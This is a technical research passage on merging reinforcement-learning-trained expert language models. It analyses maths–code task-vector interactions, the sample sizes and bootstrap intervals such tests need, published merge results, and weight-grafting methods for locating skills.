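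Neither scale is correct in general, so it makes sense to report both and be cautious when they disagree. Some interactions are present on every scale that preserves the order of the scores. In the grid above, the code vector raises the base model's score from 40 to 43 but lowers the maths expert's from 60 to 59, so no such rescaling can make the two effects equal.

Choosing problems that the base model solves between 20% and 80% of the time also reduces floor and ceiling effects. The selection needs its own set of sampled answers. If the same answers are also used to calculate the base score, the chance variation that affected which problems were selected will bias the interaction.

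### Comparing outputs directly

Accuracy measures only whether the final answer passes. A finer measure compares the probabilities two models give to each possible next token. Ramesh and colleagues used total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between those probabilities. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30%, and another gives each 50%, the distance is 0.2. The team measured interference as the average distance between the merged model and each expert on that expert's own inputs.

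For maths, two distances are useful:

- From the base checkpoint to the base checkpoint plus the code vector. This is the output version of transfer, except that it has no sign.
- From the maths vector alone to the merged model, with the maths coefficient unchanged. This shows what the code vector does once the maths vector is in place.

If the two vectors are disentangled, both distances are zero. Code problems need the same two measurements with the roles swapped.

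The text should include worked solutions as well as problems, since most of the reasoning happens in the answer. When Ramesh and colleagues adapted experts before merging, using the experts' answers along with the prompts improved the merged language models by 0.6 to 2.3 points with three merging methods and lowered the score by 0.2 with a fourth. For the circuit test, one can sample solutions once from the maths expert and run all four models over the same text. This avoids the noise of fresh samples, and each solution provides hundreds or thousands of positions to compare.

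A distance doesn't show whether the change was an improvement. Applying the interaction contrast to the log-probability of a correct solution can give a signed measure. Most tokens in a solution reflect wording and layout, so measuring only the tokens where the model evaluates its own work, such as the word after "this is", may be more informative.

Small interactions in outputs may be normal for models with a common base. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) found that the internal features of a model with two task vectors are approximately the combined features of the two single-vector models. If this also holds for RLVR experts, a near-zero contrast between maths and code would not be surprising under either hypothesis. Merging two maths experts shows how small the contrast is within a single domain.

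Ramesh and colleagues also report consistency, the share of problems an expert solved that the merged model solves too. If answers are sampled, an expert that solves every problem half the time would be only 50% consistent with itself, so the merged model's consistency should be compared with that of a second set of answers from the expert.

### How many problems the test needs

If four scores have independent errors, each with standard error s, the variances add and the interaction has a standard error of √(4s²) = 2s. Suppose success rates vary across problems with a standard deviation of 0.4. With 30 problems, s is 0.4/√30, or 7.3 percentage points. If each of the four models were tested on a separate set of 30 problems, the interaction would have a standard error of 14.6 points.

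Giving all four models the same problems makes the standard error much smaller. Each problem's four success rates give one value for the interaction, and the estimate is the average of these values over all problems. A hard problem is hard for all four models, so most of its difficulty cancels out. If the interaction varies across problems with a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error with 30 problems is 0.25/√30, or 4.6 percentage points.

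To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 3 points at the 5% significance level, the test needs

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.25 / 0.03)² ≈ 540 problems

| Problems | Standard error | Smallest interaction detectable 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (the size of AIME 2025) | 4.6 points | 12.8 points |
| 164 (the size of HumanEval) | 2.0 points | 5.5 points |
| 500 (the size of MATH500) | 1.1 points | 3.1 points |
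| 2,000 | 0.6 points | 1.6 points |

An interaction would be detectable on AIME 2025 alone only if it were four times as large as the maths expert's entire gain in Wu and colleagues' smaller model.

The value of 0.25 is an assumption, but it is reasonable for 16 sampled answers per problem. If all four models solve a problem half the time, sampling alone gives the interaction a standard deviation of √(4 × 0.25/16) = 0.25. With one answer per problem, the standard deviation would be 1, and detecting 3 points would take about 8,700 problems. Sampling more answers eventually stops helping, because the true interaction also differs between problems. If it varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, the test needs about 350 problems even with unlimited answers per problem. A pilot on 50 problems would give a rough estimate of the actual standard deviation.

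Scoring the whole grid is an inefficient way to gain precision. If errors are independent, fitting one interaction term to all 25 cells, rather than using only the four corner cells, lowers its standard error from 2s to 1.6s. Spending the same computing time on 6.25 times as many problems for the four corners would lower it to 0.8s. A good compromise is to score the full grid on a small set of problems, to see how scores vary across it, and the four corners on as many problems as possible.

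The bootstrap gives a confidence interval without assuming a bell curve:

1. Draw problems at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original set, keeping each problem's four scores together.
2. Compute the average interaction.
3. Repeat 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

McClendon used this method on the 168 AppWorld tasks. The joint model's completion rate was 16.1%, with an interval from 10.7% to 21.4%. McClendon also compared pairs of models with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one model completed and the other didn't. Each comparison of trained models had only 21 to 27 such tasks, so the test had little power. AppWorld includes several variants of each scenario, and variants probably succeed or fail together. McClendon resampled individual tasks, which can therefore make the intervals too narrow. Resampling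 whole scenarios would be safer.

A claim that two vectors are additive should require the whole interval to fall within a margin chosen beforehand, such as ±3 points. Including zero isn't enough, because an interval from −8 to +10 points is compatible with either strong redundancy or strong synergy.

### Variation between training runs

Testing on more problems reduces uncertainty only about the particular checkpoints tested. A second maths run might have produced a different interaction with the same code expert, and bootstrapping over problems doesn't capture that variation between training runs.

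Two experts per domain give four maths–code merges, but the results are not independent because each expert appears in two merges. Suppose two maths experts have interactions of −6 and −2 with the same code expert. The average is −4, with a standard error of 2. With only two runs, a 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors either way, from about −29 to +21. With five runs, it would extend 2.8 standard errors either way.

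Few researchers could afford five runs per domain. McClendon suggests estimating the variation from neighbouring checkpoints in the same run, which requires no extra training. Those checkpoints share most of their training, so they probably vary less than separate runs would. With two runs per domain, it is most useful to report every merge individually. If all four maths–code interactions are close to zero and the maths–maths and code–code interactions are both strongly negative, the difference is probably real, even though two runs are too few to give a narrow interval.

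## What published merges of reinforcement-learning experts show

Published merges of RLVR experts give some evidence about how maths and code training combine. Researchers made these merges to build one model with many skills, or to learn which kinds of training produce models that merge well. They didn't merge two experts from the same domain, or score a single task vector at the coefficient it had in the merge, but the published scores still allow some of the calculations described above.

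### Pairs of experts

*To Mix or To Merge* is the most useful source because it reports scores for a merge of just a maths expert and a coding expert. Its first version used four experts, in maths, coding, science and instruction following, each trained for 200 steps. The later version, described above, used five experts and 400 steps. Both merged pairs of experts with TIES.

In the first version, the base checkpoint scored 54.9% on AIME 2024 and the maths expert scored 71.5%. On LiveCodeBench v5, the base scored 51.3% and the coding expert scored 59.4%. The table shows the results of adding a second expert to each of these two experts. The last column is the interaction, calculated here from unrounded scores.

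| Problems | Second expert | Second expert alone | Score if the gains added up | Merged | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Coding | 60.8 | 77.4 | 72.1 | −5.3 |
| Maths | Science | 63.7 | 80.3 | 68.4 | −11.8 |
| Maths | Instruction following | 64.1 | 80.7 | 69.6 | −11.0 |
| Code | Maths | 57.0 | 65.1 | 58.0 | −7.2 |
| Code | Science | 58.8 | 66.9 | 58.7 | −8.2 |
| Code | Instruction following | 59.1 | 67.2 | 59.6 | −7.6 |

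Each second expert improves performance by itself, but every merge gains less than the sum of its experts' separate gains, so the task vectors look redundant. The maths–coding merge retains 104% of the maths expert's gain on maths and 82% of the coding expert's gain on code. Either a shared circuit near its ceiling or a gated circuit would explain the maths result. Parallel circuits would not explain why the coding expert helps with maths at all. The 100% limit on accuracy explains little of the shortfall, since adding the gains in log-odds still predicts 76.2%, which is above the merged model's score.

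The redundancy between maths and coding looks weaker in the later version. On AIME 2024, the base scored 56.0%, the maths expert 77.7%, the coding expert 61.6% and their merge 80.3%. Adding the two experts' gains predicts 83.2%, or 81.4% if they are added in log-odds, so the merge fell short by about 3 points or 1 point, respectively. The same merge scored 60.4% on LiveCodeBench v5, below the coding expert's 65.0%. Merging maths with science gave 75.1% on AIME 2024, less than the maths expert, although the science expert also scored above the base.

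TIES could have produced much of this redundancy, because it averages changes that have the same sign, but averaging doesn't easily explain the difference between partners. The science vector helps maths more than the coding vector does, yet gives a lower merged score. This may be because the science vector is longer. TIES keeps the larger change when two signs conflict, so it would then discard more of the maths vector.

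Chance is another explanation, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The later version lists AIME 2025 results problem by problem for the maths expert and the joint model, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The joint model scored 3.3 points higher on average, but three problems account for more than the whole difference. (The paper's text counts 16 problems on which joint training helped and 11 on which it hurt, but its table shows 12 and 9, with nine ties.)

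The difference between the two models has a standard deviation of 17 points across problems. An interaction is a difference between two such differences. If the two differences are independent, the interaction has a standard deviation of about 24 points, close to the 25 assumed earlier, and a standard error of 4.4 points on 30 problems. So the maths–coding interaction could easily be zero. The interactions with science and with instruction following are probably real, though TIES may have caused them.

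The study attributes the better merges to what it calls policy neighbourhoods. An expert is a neighbour of a domain if, on that domain's problems, the expert and the multi-domain model assign nearly the same probabilities to the expert's answers. The coding expert is a neighbour of maths, but the maths expert isn't a neighbour of coding. This matches the first version's pairwise results, where merging the two experts raised the maths score by 0.6 points and lowered the code score by 1.4, though both changes are small enough to be chance. The definition also compares each expert with a model that already combines the domains, so it mostly describes which experts the combined model resembles.

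### A gain that almost any training gives

The code scores suggest that much of what these experts share is not reasoning about code. In the first version, the coding expert gained 8.1 points on LiveCodeBench v5, the science expert 7.5 and the maths expert 5.7. The instruction-following expert gained 7.8 points, 96% of the coding expert's gain, although it had trained on constraints such as required keywords and length limits. All four training runs probably fixed some general weakness in the base checkpoint, such as failing to finish answers within the 32,000-token limit, but the scores don't show what it was.

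A general weakness needs fixing only once, which would explain why no second expert added much to the coding expert. The fix would be a shared change, present in both task vectors, but it would not show whether maths and code use the same checker.

The results of merging all four experts also suggest a shared quantity. Averaging them, which gives each vector a coefficient of 0.25, scored 60.4% on LiveCodeBench v5, slightly above the coding expert. Task arithmetic, presumably with a larger coefficient, scored 50.6%, below the base checkpoint, even though each of the four vectors raises the score by itself. The toy checker behaves the same way when its sensitivity overshoots the best setting. The maths score instead rose from 66.7% with averaging to 74.3% with task arithmetic, so the best strength for maths seems to be too high for code.

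Answer length is an obvious candidate for this quantity. When Wu and colleagues raised the merge coefficient for Qwen3-8B from 0.3 to 1.0, the average answer grew from 2,042 tokens to 7,334. The share of answers with a separate reasoning trace, which the prompt format was meant to prevent, rose from about 0% to 66%. Their model can switch between thinking and non-thinking modes, and they suspect that large coefficients weaken whatever keeps it in non-thinking mode. The experts in *To Mix or To Merge* started from a different checkpoint, so the code scores in that paper may have fallen for another reason.

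### Judging answers in the other domain

The first version of *To Mix or To Merge* also includes a rare measurement of how well models check their own answers. Each model judged its answers to AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench problems. It saw either only the final answer and decided whether that answer was correct, or only the reasoning and decided whether it supported a correct answer. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

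| Model | Maths, from answer | Maths, from reasoning | Code, from answer | Code, from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | 57.1 | 62.9 | 69.9 | 71.8 |
| Maths expert | 70.6 | 67.3 | 69.9 | 71.2 |
| Coding expert | 71.0 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 78.1 |
| Merge of all four experts | 70.8 | 71.0 | 78.7 | 77.6 |

Training on code improved the judging of maths at least as much as training on maths did, but training on maths didn't improve the judging of code. If maths training had strengthened a single checker that serves both domains, it should have improved the judging of code too. The result is consistent with separate checkers for maths and code, with maths training that only opened a maths gate, or with a shared checker that was already good enough for code.

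The gain in judging maths is weak evidence of better judgement, because each model judged its own answers, and a judge that calls every answer correct is right as often as the answers are. Doing that would have given the merged model about 71.7%, slightly more than its actual 70.8%. The base checkpoint scored 57.1%, only two points above its 54.9% accuracy in answering. The coding expert beat this baseline by about six points and the maths expert by about four, but with 30 problems and four answers to each, neither margin is reliable. A better test would have every model judge the same set of answers, half of them wrong.

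### Retention across five domains

Wu and colleagues merged five experts at once by adding their task vectors with a coefficient of 0.6. They scored every expert on every benchmark, so we can calculate both retention and transfer. The table covers the fully fine-tuned experts. GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science, IFEval and IFBench test instruction following, and BFCL v3 tests tool use. The fourth column is the sum of the gains and losses that all five 4B experts cause on a benchmark, multiplied by 0.6. This is the gain the merge would have if every effect were additive and proportional to the coefficient.

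| Benchmark | Own expert's gain, 4B | Merge's gain, 4B | Additive prediction, 4B | Retention, 4B | Retention, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 181% | 111% |
| AIME 2026 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 160% | 113% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.0 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 124% | 129% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 129% | 100% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 105% | 110% |
| IFEval | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 75% | 77% |
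| IFBench | 18.7 | 10.7 | 11.9 | 57% | 66% |
| BFCL v3 | 8.3 | 7.9 | −0.6 | 95% | 78% |

The merge keeps all of the experts' gains in maths, science and code, but only part of the gain in instruction following. The five separately trained LoRA experts show the same contrast. Stacking their 4B adapters kept 125% of the gain on AIME 2026 but 54% of the gain on IFBench.

Wu and colleagues conclude that maths, science and code reinforce one another, while instruction following gets no help from the rest. But the low retention on IFBench needn't involve interference. The merge contains 60% of the instruction-following vector and retains 57% of its gain, as one would expect if the other four vectors did nothing. A merge at full strength might have kept nearly all of the gain. This fits well with parallel circuits, but also with runs that each open their own gate, since the two explanations make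 identical predictions.

The proportional prediction is only a rough guide because gains don't grow linearly with the coefficient. Averaging the five 4B experts, each at a coefficient of 0.2, kept only 11% of the IFBench gain. For Qwen3-8B, raising the coefficient from 0.2 to 0.6 increased the AIME 2026 gain from 2.9 points to 28.7, about tenfold. A purely quadratic effect would grow ninefold. The curvature may come partly from interactions between experts and partly from the maths vector alone. Longer answers may also contribute, since the merged 8B model's answers were longer than the experts' at a coefficient of about 0.5.

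Across the two AIME sets, the 4B merge gained an average of 7.2 points, compared with an additive prediction of 4.2. With 60 problems, the excess could be chance, so additivity remains plausible for maths. Both shared and gated circuits can produce additivity.

The clearest departure from additivity is on BFCL v3. On the 4B model, the instruction-following expert scores 9.8 points below the base. If the experts' effects were additive, that loss would have wiped out the tool-use expert's 8.3-point gain, but the merge kept 95% of it. The tool-use vector seems to repair whatever the instruction-following vector damages, so the two probably act on something in common, possibly just the format of a tool call. Their effects might also be highly nonlinear, with the damage appearing only when the instruction-following vector is near full strength.

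### How little maths and code help each other

Among the five domains, the evidence for shared circuits is strongest for maths and science. Maths training raised GPQA-Diamond by 4.6 points on the 4B model and 6.4 on the 8B model, about as much as science training did. Science training raised the average AIME score by 2.8 and 3.4 points, respectively. These gains could have a simpler explanation, since many science questions require calculation, which maths training also practises.

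The effects between maths and code are much smaller. This table gives the average change on the two AIME sets or the two LiveCodeBench versions after training on another domain.

| Effect | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding on maths | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Tool use on maths | −0.2 | +1.5 |
| Maths on code | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| Tool use on code | +0.6 | +0.3 |

Training on coding doesn't clearly help maths any more than training on tool use does, so the claim that all three reasoning domains reinforce one another rests mainly on maths and science. In *To Mix or To Merge*, training on coding raised the AIME 2024 score by 5.9 points at 200 steps, and training on maths raised the LiveCodeBench v5 score by 5.7. Wu and colleagues started from checkpoints that had already been through Qwen's post-training, which may have fixed the general weakness that almost any training reduced in the other study. If so,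 little transfer remains for a shared reasoning circuit to explain.

### Weight geometry and transfer

The two studies measured similarity between task vectors differently, and only one measure tracks behaviour. The first version of *To Mix or To Merge* compared the vectors' support in layer 17. The Jaccard overlap was between 0.43 and 0.49 for every pair of domains and every type of weight matrix, against 0.18 for random masks. Maths overlapped slightly more with instruction following (0.47 to 0.49) than with coding (0.44 to 0.47). In the later version, tool use and coding have exactly the same overlap with maths. The overlap varies too little between pairs to show which domains share circuits.

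The later version also varied the threshold for counting a weight as changed. Raising it from 0.1% to 1% of the weight's size lowered the chance overlap from 0.18 to 0.05, but the maths–coding overlap fell only from 0.45 to 0.41. A high relative threshold mostly selects weights that were small in the base checkpoint, so two unrelated runs would tend to select the same ones, as they can with rounding. The high overlap therefore doesn't mean that the most important changes are shared.

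Wu and colleagues measured the cosine mainly in layer 16, where reinforcement learning changes the weights more than the layer's size would predict. For maths and science, it was 0.022 on the 4B model and 0.051 on the 8B model. For maths and code, it was 0.010 and 0.008, respectively. For every pair that included instruction following or tool use, it was at most 0.0023 in absolute value. In every layer, the average cosine was higher for pairs of reasoning domains than for the other pairs.

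They then plotted each pair's cosine against its transfer, averaged over both directions. Maths and science had the highest cosine and the most transfer on both models, while instruction following and tool use had the lowest cosine and the least transfer on the 4B model. This fits the earlier argument that the cosine should predict transfer when training moves along the gradient. The result is stronger evidence than support overlap that maths and science training make related changes, but a general component, such as a preference for longer working, could produce the same pattern without a common circuit.

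The relation also fails to predict large effects. Instruction-following training lowered the 4B model's tool-use score by 9.8 points, even though the cosine between the two vectors was close to zero. As in the AppWorld study, no domain has a second expert, so there is no same-domain cosine to compare with the maths–code cosine of 0.01.

### Which problems the merged models solve

Both teams also checked whether merged models solve new problems. *To Mix or To Merge* measured how much each model's success rate on each problem improved over the base checkpoint's, counting declines as zero. It combined the four experts' gains into one list by taking the largest gain on each problem, then used cosine similarity to compare that list with the gains of the merged model and the jointly trained model. The merged model's gains were closer to the experts' than the jointly trained model's were, so merging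 seems to preserve the experts' gains, while joint training produces partly different ones.

Agreement was highest in maths, and the study suggests that mathematical skills are more uniform and resist interference. Measurement error could also explain the higher agreement. The later version's settings are 64 sampled answers per AIME problem, eight per LiveCodeBench v5 problem and one per IFBench problem. Random errors lower the cosine even between two measurements of the same model, so benchmarks with fewer answers per problem should appear less consistent.

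Wu and colleagues measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With one attempt, the 4B merge, the joint model and a model distilled from the experts all beat the base checkpoint on the two AIME sets. Their advantage shrank as k grew, and at 32 attempts the team could not distinguish any of them from the base.

The merged model therefore seems to find more reliably the solutions that the base checkpoint could already reach. This makes it less likely that either run built a new reasoning circuit, and it is consistent with domain-specific gates that activate existing circuits more often. It is also consistent with the other hypotheses, because training can strengthen an existing shared circuit or two existing parallel ones. With 60 problems, a small increase in what the model can solve could have gone unnoticed.

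### Why reinforcement learning makes merging easier

Merges may be near-additive simply because reinforcement learning changes a model so little. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared merges of experts trained by supervised fine-tuning with merges of experts trained by reinforcement learning in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and five tasks: maths, code, instruction following, ranking, and logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. They merged the experts in pairs and averaged each task's score over the four pairs that included its expert.

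Merging with task arithmetic at a coefficient of 0.7 lowered the supervised experts' average score by 18% and the reinforcement-learning experts' by 8%. Maths scores fell by 15% and 3% respectively, and code scores by 7% and 3%. Experts trained with two other reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE++, also did better than the supervised experts.

These percentages are relative to the expert's whole score, not its gain from training. The maths expert scored 64.6 and its merges 62.6, a loss of two points. If the model had scored 61 before reinforcement learning, those two points would be more than half of the expert's gain. The study doesn't report that starting score, so neither retention nor the interaction can be calculated.

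Ren and colleagues propose several reasons for the difference:

- Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, which calls for smaller changes. The maths weight change had a length of 6.50 after ordinary supervised training, 2.36 after supervised training on the original model's own answers and 0.78 after reinforcement learning.
- The advantages shrink as the model improves, whereas supervised training keeps pushing.
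- Reinforcement learning also learns from wrong answers. When the team removed their influence, the experts scored lower on their own tasks and lost more in merges.

The lengths alone could explain most of the result, because the interaction scales with their product. For maths and code, that product is 50.4 after supervised training and 0.55 after reinforcement learning, about 90 times smaller. So we should expect much weaker interactions between reinforcement-learning experts even if they changed the same circuits. Part of the gap in length may come from the learning rate, which was five times higher for supervised training.

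The team's main measure of conflict has the same limitation. It multiplies two task vectors weight by weight, keeps the negative products and takes their norm. Halving both vectors cuts this number to a quarter without changing either vector's direction. The proof that conflicts shrink also assumes that the size of each update scales with the size of the advantage, but the usual optimiser rescales updates and partly removes that link.

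Some of the evidence depends on the direction of the weight changes. Among the weights that changed most, the changes had conflicting signs less often between reinforcement-learning experts than between supervised ones. The team also moved each expert either towards the merged model or an equal distance in a random direction. Random moves did little harm to either kind of expert, while moves towards the merged model hurt the supervised experts and left the reinforcement-learning experts stable. The damage to the supervised experts therefore depended on the direction of the move, not just its distance. For the reinforcement-learning experts, the moves may have been too short to reveal any conflict.

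The logic puzzles are an exception to the small losses, probably because merging diluted the expert's vector. The reinforcement-learning expert scored 85.2, while its merges averaged 37.8 with coefficients of 0.5 and 60.7 with coefficients of 0.7. The higher coefficients added more of both vectors and raised the score, so the partner's vector was probably not the main problem. As with IFBench, a large loss after merging may be weak evidence about whether circuits are shared.

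### Conflict during joint training

Domains can also interfere with each other before any merge. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on maths and general chat, either in sequence or mixed together. The maths reward came from checking the final answer, and the chat reward came from a second model that scored replies. The study didn't train a separate code expert.

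Training on maths first limited what the model later learned about chat, leaving it 9.6 points below a chat-only model. In the other order, the final maths score was only 1.3 points below that of a maths-only model, but the maths training greatly reduced the earlier chat gains. A model trained on both domains together did worse on maths than the maths-only model, even when 90% of the problems were maths.

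One proposed cause is entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Maths training usually lowered it and chat training raised it. Low entropy leaves less variety among sampled answers, so a model that starts chat training after maths explores less. Entropy affects every domain, but it isn't a reasoning circuit. Differences in entropy could therefore cause conflict between two experts whether or not they share reasoning circuits.

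This is consistent with the small losses from joint training in *To Mix or To Merge*, which used only domains with automatic checks and did not include chat. It suggests that interference depends heavily on the kind of reward and the style of answer, neither of which gives much evidence about whether domains share reasoning circuits.

Cai and colleagues also measured the gradients during mixed training of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the maths and chat gradients often pointed in opposing directions. A known remedy, gradient surgery, checks whether the inner product of two gradients is negative and, if so, removes from each the part that opposes the other. Cai and colleagues applied it separately to each module of the network. This raised average scores across maths, chat and instruction following by 4.3 points on Llama and 4.5 on Qwen over ordinary mixed training, and it also beat surgery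 on the whole gradient at once.

Suppose the inner product of two gradients is +3 in one module and −1 in another. The total is +2, so surgery on the whole gradient changes nothing, while module-level surgery removes the conflict in the second module. Similarly, two task vectors can have a near-zero cosine overall but still conflict in some modules, and a merge that adds every module at once would show only the net effect.

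## Grafting selected weights from one expert into another

Transplanting one group of weights at a time can separate module effects that cancel out in a full merge. Suppose copying six layers from the maths expert into the base checkpoint is enough to produce most of the expert's gain on maths problems. If copying the same layers from the code expert works nearly as well on those problems, that would be more direct evidence of a shared mechanism than any score from a full merge.

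A mask γ describes a graft. It has a 1 for every weight that gets the maths expert's change and a 0 for every other weight. With u and v again as the maths and code task vectors, and multiplication done weight by weight, three models are useful:

| Model | Formula | What its maths score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Graft | base + γu | How much of the gain the chosen weights produce by themselves |
| Complement | base + (1 − γ)u | How much of the gain remains without them |
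| Exchange | base + γu + (1 − γ)v | Whether the code expert's changes can replace the missing maths changes |

### Whole layers and modules

The simplest grafts copy complete layers, or one type of module such as the feed-forward networks.

1. Copy one layer from the expert into the base checkpoint and score the result.
2. Copy the same layer from the base checkpoint into the expert and score that too.
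3. Repeat for every layer, and then for growing blocks of layers.
4. Do the same for each type of module.

The growing blocks are necessary because a change in one layer may have little effect until a later layer responds to it. In the earlier toy model, where a circuit contributes gate × machinery, opening the gate adds 1, improving the machinery adds 0.5, and doing both adds 2. Someone who tested the two changes separately would account for only 1.5 of the 2 and might wrongly conclude that a third change was missing.

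These grafts need no training. Grafting each layer of a 36-layer model separately in both directions produces 72 models, so it makes sense to screen them by the probability they assign to fixed correct solutions, then sample answers only from the most interesting ones.

### A mask learned from data

The useful weights may be scattered across many layers. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for very small sets of weights that carry a skill. They used supervised training to fine-tune RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 13 text-classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive. Their search for a mask works as follows:

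1. Start with a mask that selects the few weights that moved furthest during training.
2. Give every weight in the model an adjustable number between 0 and 1 for how far to reverse its place in the mask. All of these numbers start near 0.
3. Build the grafted model, measure its loss on the task, and adjust the numbers by gradient descent. The base and expert weights stay fixed.
4. Stop after 100 steps and keep the resulting set of weights.

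Grafting fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of the model, kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on every task. With the larger training sets, the grafted models averaged 91.3% accuracy on single-sentence tasks, compared with 92.0% for the fine-tuned models, and 80.9% on two-sentence tasks, compared with 84.3%. They gave the same answers as the fine-tuned models on 95.2% of single-sentence examples and 88.9% of two-sentence examples. Grafting the same number of weights did much worse when they were chosen at random or because they had changed most during fine-tuning.

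The 95% is a share of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, not of its gain from training. On QNLI, the fine-tuned model scored 88.0% and the graft 84.7%. QNLI has two possible answers, so if the original model guessed at random, it would have scored about 50%, and the graft recovered 34.7 of the 38 points gained, or 91%.

Searching for a mask is a form of training, because choosing which weights to change can improve the model. A learned mask might therefore create some of the skill it appears to locate. One way to check is to shuffle the task vector's entries within each matrix and run the same search again. If the shuffled changes also produce a small graft that works well, the search isn't locating the skill.

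Panigrahi and colleagues found small grafts that worked in models they trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. When they trained on a single task with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, they found no good graft of this size unless they also penalised the total movement of the weights. Failing to find a small graft in an RLVR expert would therefore not show that its skill is spread across the whole model.

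They also trained one model on eight tasks together and learned a separate mask for each task. They then measured what share of the jointly trained model's gain each mask recovered on every task.

The masks overlapped little, and each one mostly helped with its own task and a few similar ones. A sentiment mask, for example, helped with another sentiment task. Some transfer went only one way. The mask for MRPC, where the task is to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases, helped with QQP, a similar task with pairs of questions, but the QQP mask didn't help with MRPC. The QNLI mask also helped with QQP, presumably because both tasks contain questions. This kind of transfer may come from similar inputs rather than a shared skill.

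Applying several masks at once kept about 70% of the gains on the chosen tasks and related ones, with little gain on other tasks. Ten more steps of gradient descent raised the share kept to about 80%.

The joint model in the maths–code test would allow the same analysis. One could learn a maths mask and a code mask from it, then score each graft on the other domain. Both masks would select from the same weight changes, so differences between training runs couldn't affect the comparison. Since rewards from a checker have no gradient with respect to the mask, learning the masks would need a substitute loss, such as the negative log-probability of correct solutions.

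### Weights switched at chosen positions

A mask can also vary from token to token. Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, introduced this as dynamic weight grafting:

1. For each token, choose which components will use the expert's weights.
2. Process the token with that mixture of base and expert weights.
3. Store the resulting keys and values, which later tokens read through attention.
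4. Move to the next token and choose again.

A weight graft changes only the computation at the chosen place, whereas activation patching, a related method, replaces an intermediate result and so can discard what earlier layers computed.

The study tested facts rather than reasoning, and it also used supervised fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues taught four language models, each with 1 to 3 billion parameters, which actors had appeared together in invented films. They then prompted the models with phrases such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" and counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the five most likely next tokens.

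In all four models, using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned accuracy. Using them at every other position instead recovered almost none, so the models needed fine-tuned weights at one or both of those positions. In some models, one position was enough for many prompts. Gemma scored 53% with fine-tuned weights at only the last token, compared with 100% when fully fine-tuned, and GPT-2 XL scored 28% with them at only the first actor's name.

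Another experiment in this study is the closest precedent for exchanging a gate and its machinery. It combined three models:

- the original pretrained model
- a "task" model, fine-tuned on sentences of the same form about other actors
- a "relation" model, fine-tuned on the facts in the test

At the last token, they combined the task model's attention weights with the relation model's attention output matrix and feed-forward networks. The output matrix writes the attention heads' results to the model's internal state. When they also used the task model's attention at the actor's name, accuracy was 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama. So parts from models that had learned different facts could work together, with one finding the relevant information and the other supplying the answer. But both models had learned the same kind of sentence, so this doesn't show that parts would work together across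 domains as different as maths and code.

One could give a reasoning model a fixed text such as "17 × 6 = 112, which is" and use the code expert's weights only at the word "is". If that raised the probability of "wrong", the code expert's changes would have improved the judgement of an arithmetic error. Answer length couldn't explain the result, because every model receives the same text. The test would also need correct equations, since a model could learn to say "wrong" more often in general.

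### Changes that only one agent made

The most relevant grafts for reinforcement learning come from Yuan and colleagues, who developed the RAM merging method. They took the coding, tool-use and memory agents described earlier, added only one agent's unique changes to the base model, and scored the result in all three domains.

Each agent's unique changes substantially improved performance in its own domain and did almost no harm in the others, where they occasionally helped. Reducing these changes to a third of their size, as averaging three agents would, sharply lowered the gain. The coding agent's unique changes cover only about 0.2% of the model's weights.

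The scores of the complete agents cast doubt on this apparent evidence that each domain has its own circuit. On LiveBench's coding problems, the base model scored 28.4%, the coding agent 37.7% and the memory agent 39.3%. The memory agent gained more even though its training, by definition, left the coding agent's unique weights essentially unchanged. Changing those weights may be enough to improve coding, but it isn't necessary. Training might have improved the same circuit in both agents through different weights, or improved different circuits that both help with coding.

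Whether a weight counts as unique also depends on which agents are compared. When Yuan and colleagues added two more agents to the comparison, the share of the tool-use agent's changes that counted as unique fell from 40.8% to 26.1%, and the memory agent's share fell from 47.5% to 21.9%, although both agents were the same as before. To show that unique weights matter more than others, one would also need to test grafts of equal size taken from weights that several agents changed.

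Changes unique to one expert can also harm other domains. *ResMerge* (Sun, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used RAM to merge three reasoning experts trained from Qwen2.5-7B. One of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero, had almost lost the ability to use tools, averaging 2.3% on four tool-use tests, compared with 45.6% for the base model. The RAM merge averaged 1.2%, whereas the task arithmetic merge averaged 32.5%. RAM keeps unique changes at full strength, so some of the harmful changes were probably unique to that expert. The evidence is indirect, because a TIES merge, which chooses weights differently, did equally badly.

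### The leading direction and the remainder

A graft can also select patterns of change instead of individual weights. Sun and colleagues divided each expert's task vector this way:

1. For every weight matrix, compute the singular value decomposition of the expert's change.
2. Put the strongest pattern into a "head".
3. Put all the other patterns into a remainder.
4. Add only the heads to the base model, or only the remainders, and score each graft.

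The head here is part of a weight change, not an attention head. In a matrix with 4,000 rows and columns, the head contains one pattern and the remainder can contain up to 3,999. Even so, either part alone recovered much of the ability that reinforcement learning had added, and sometimes more than the complete task vector did. In supervised experts, each part recovered less.

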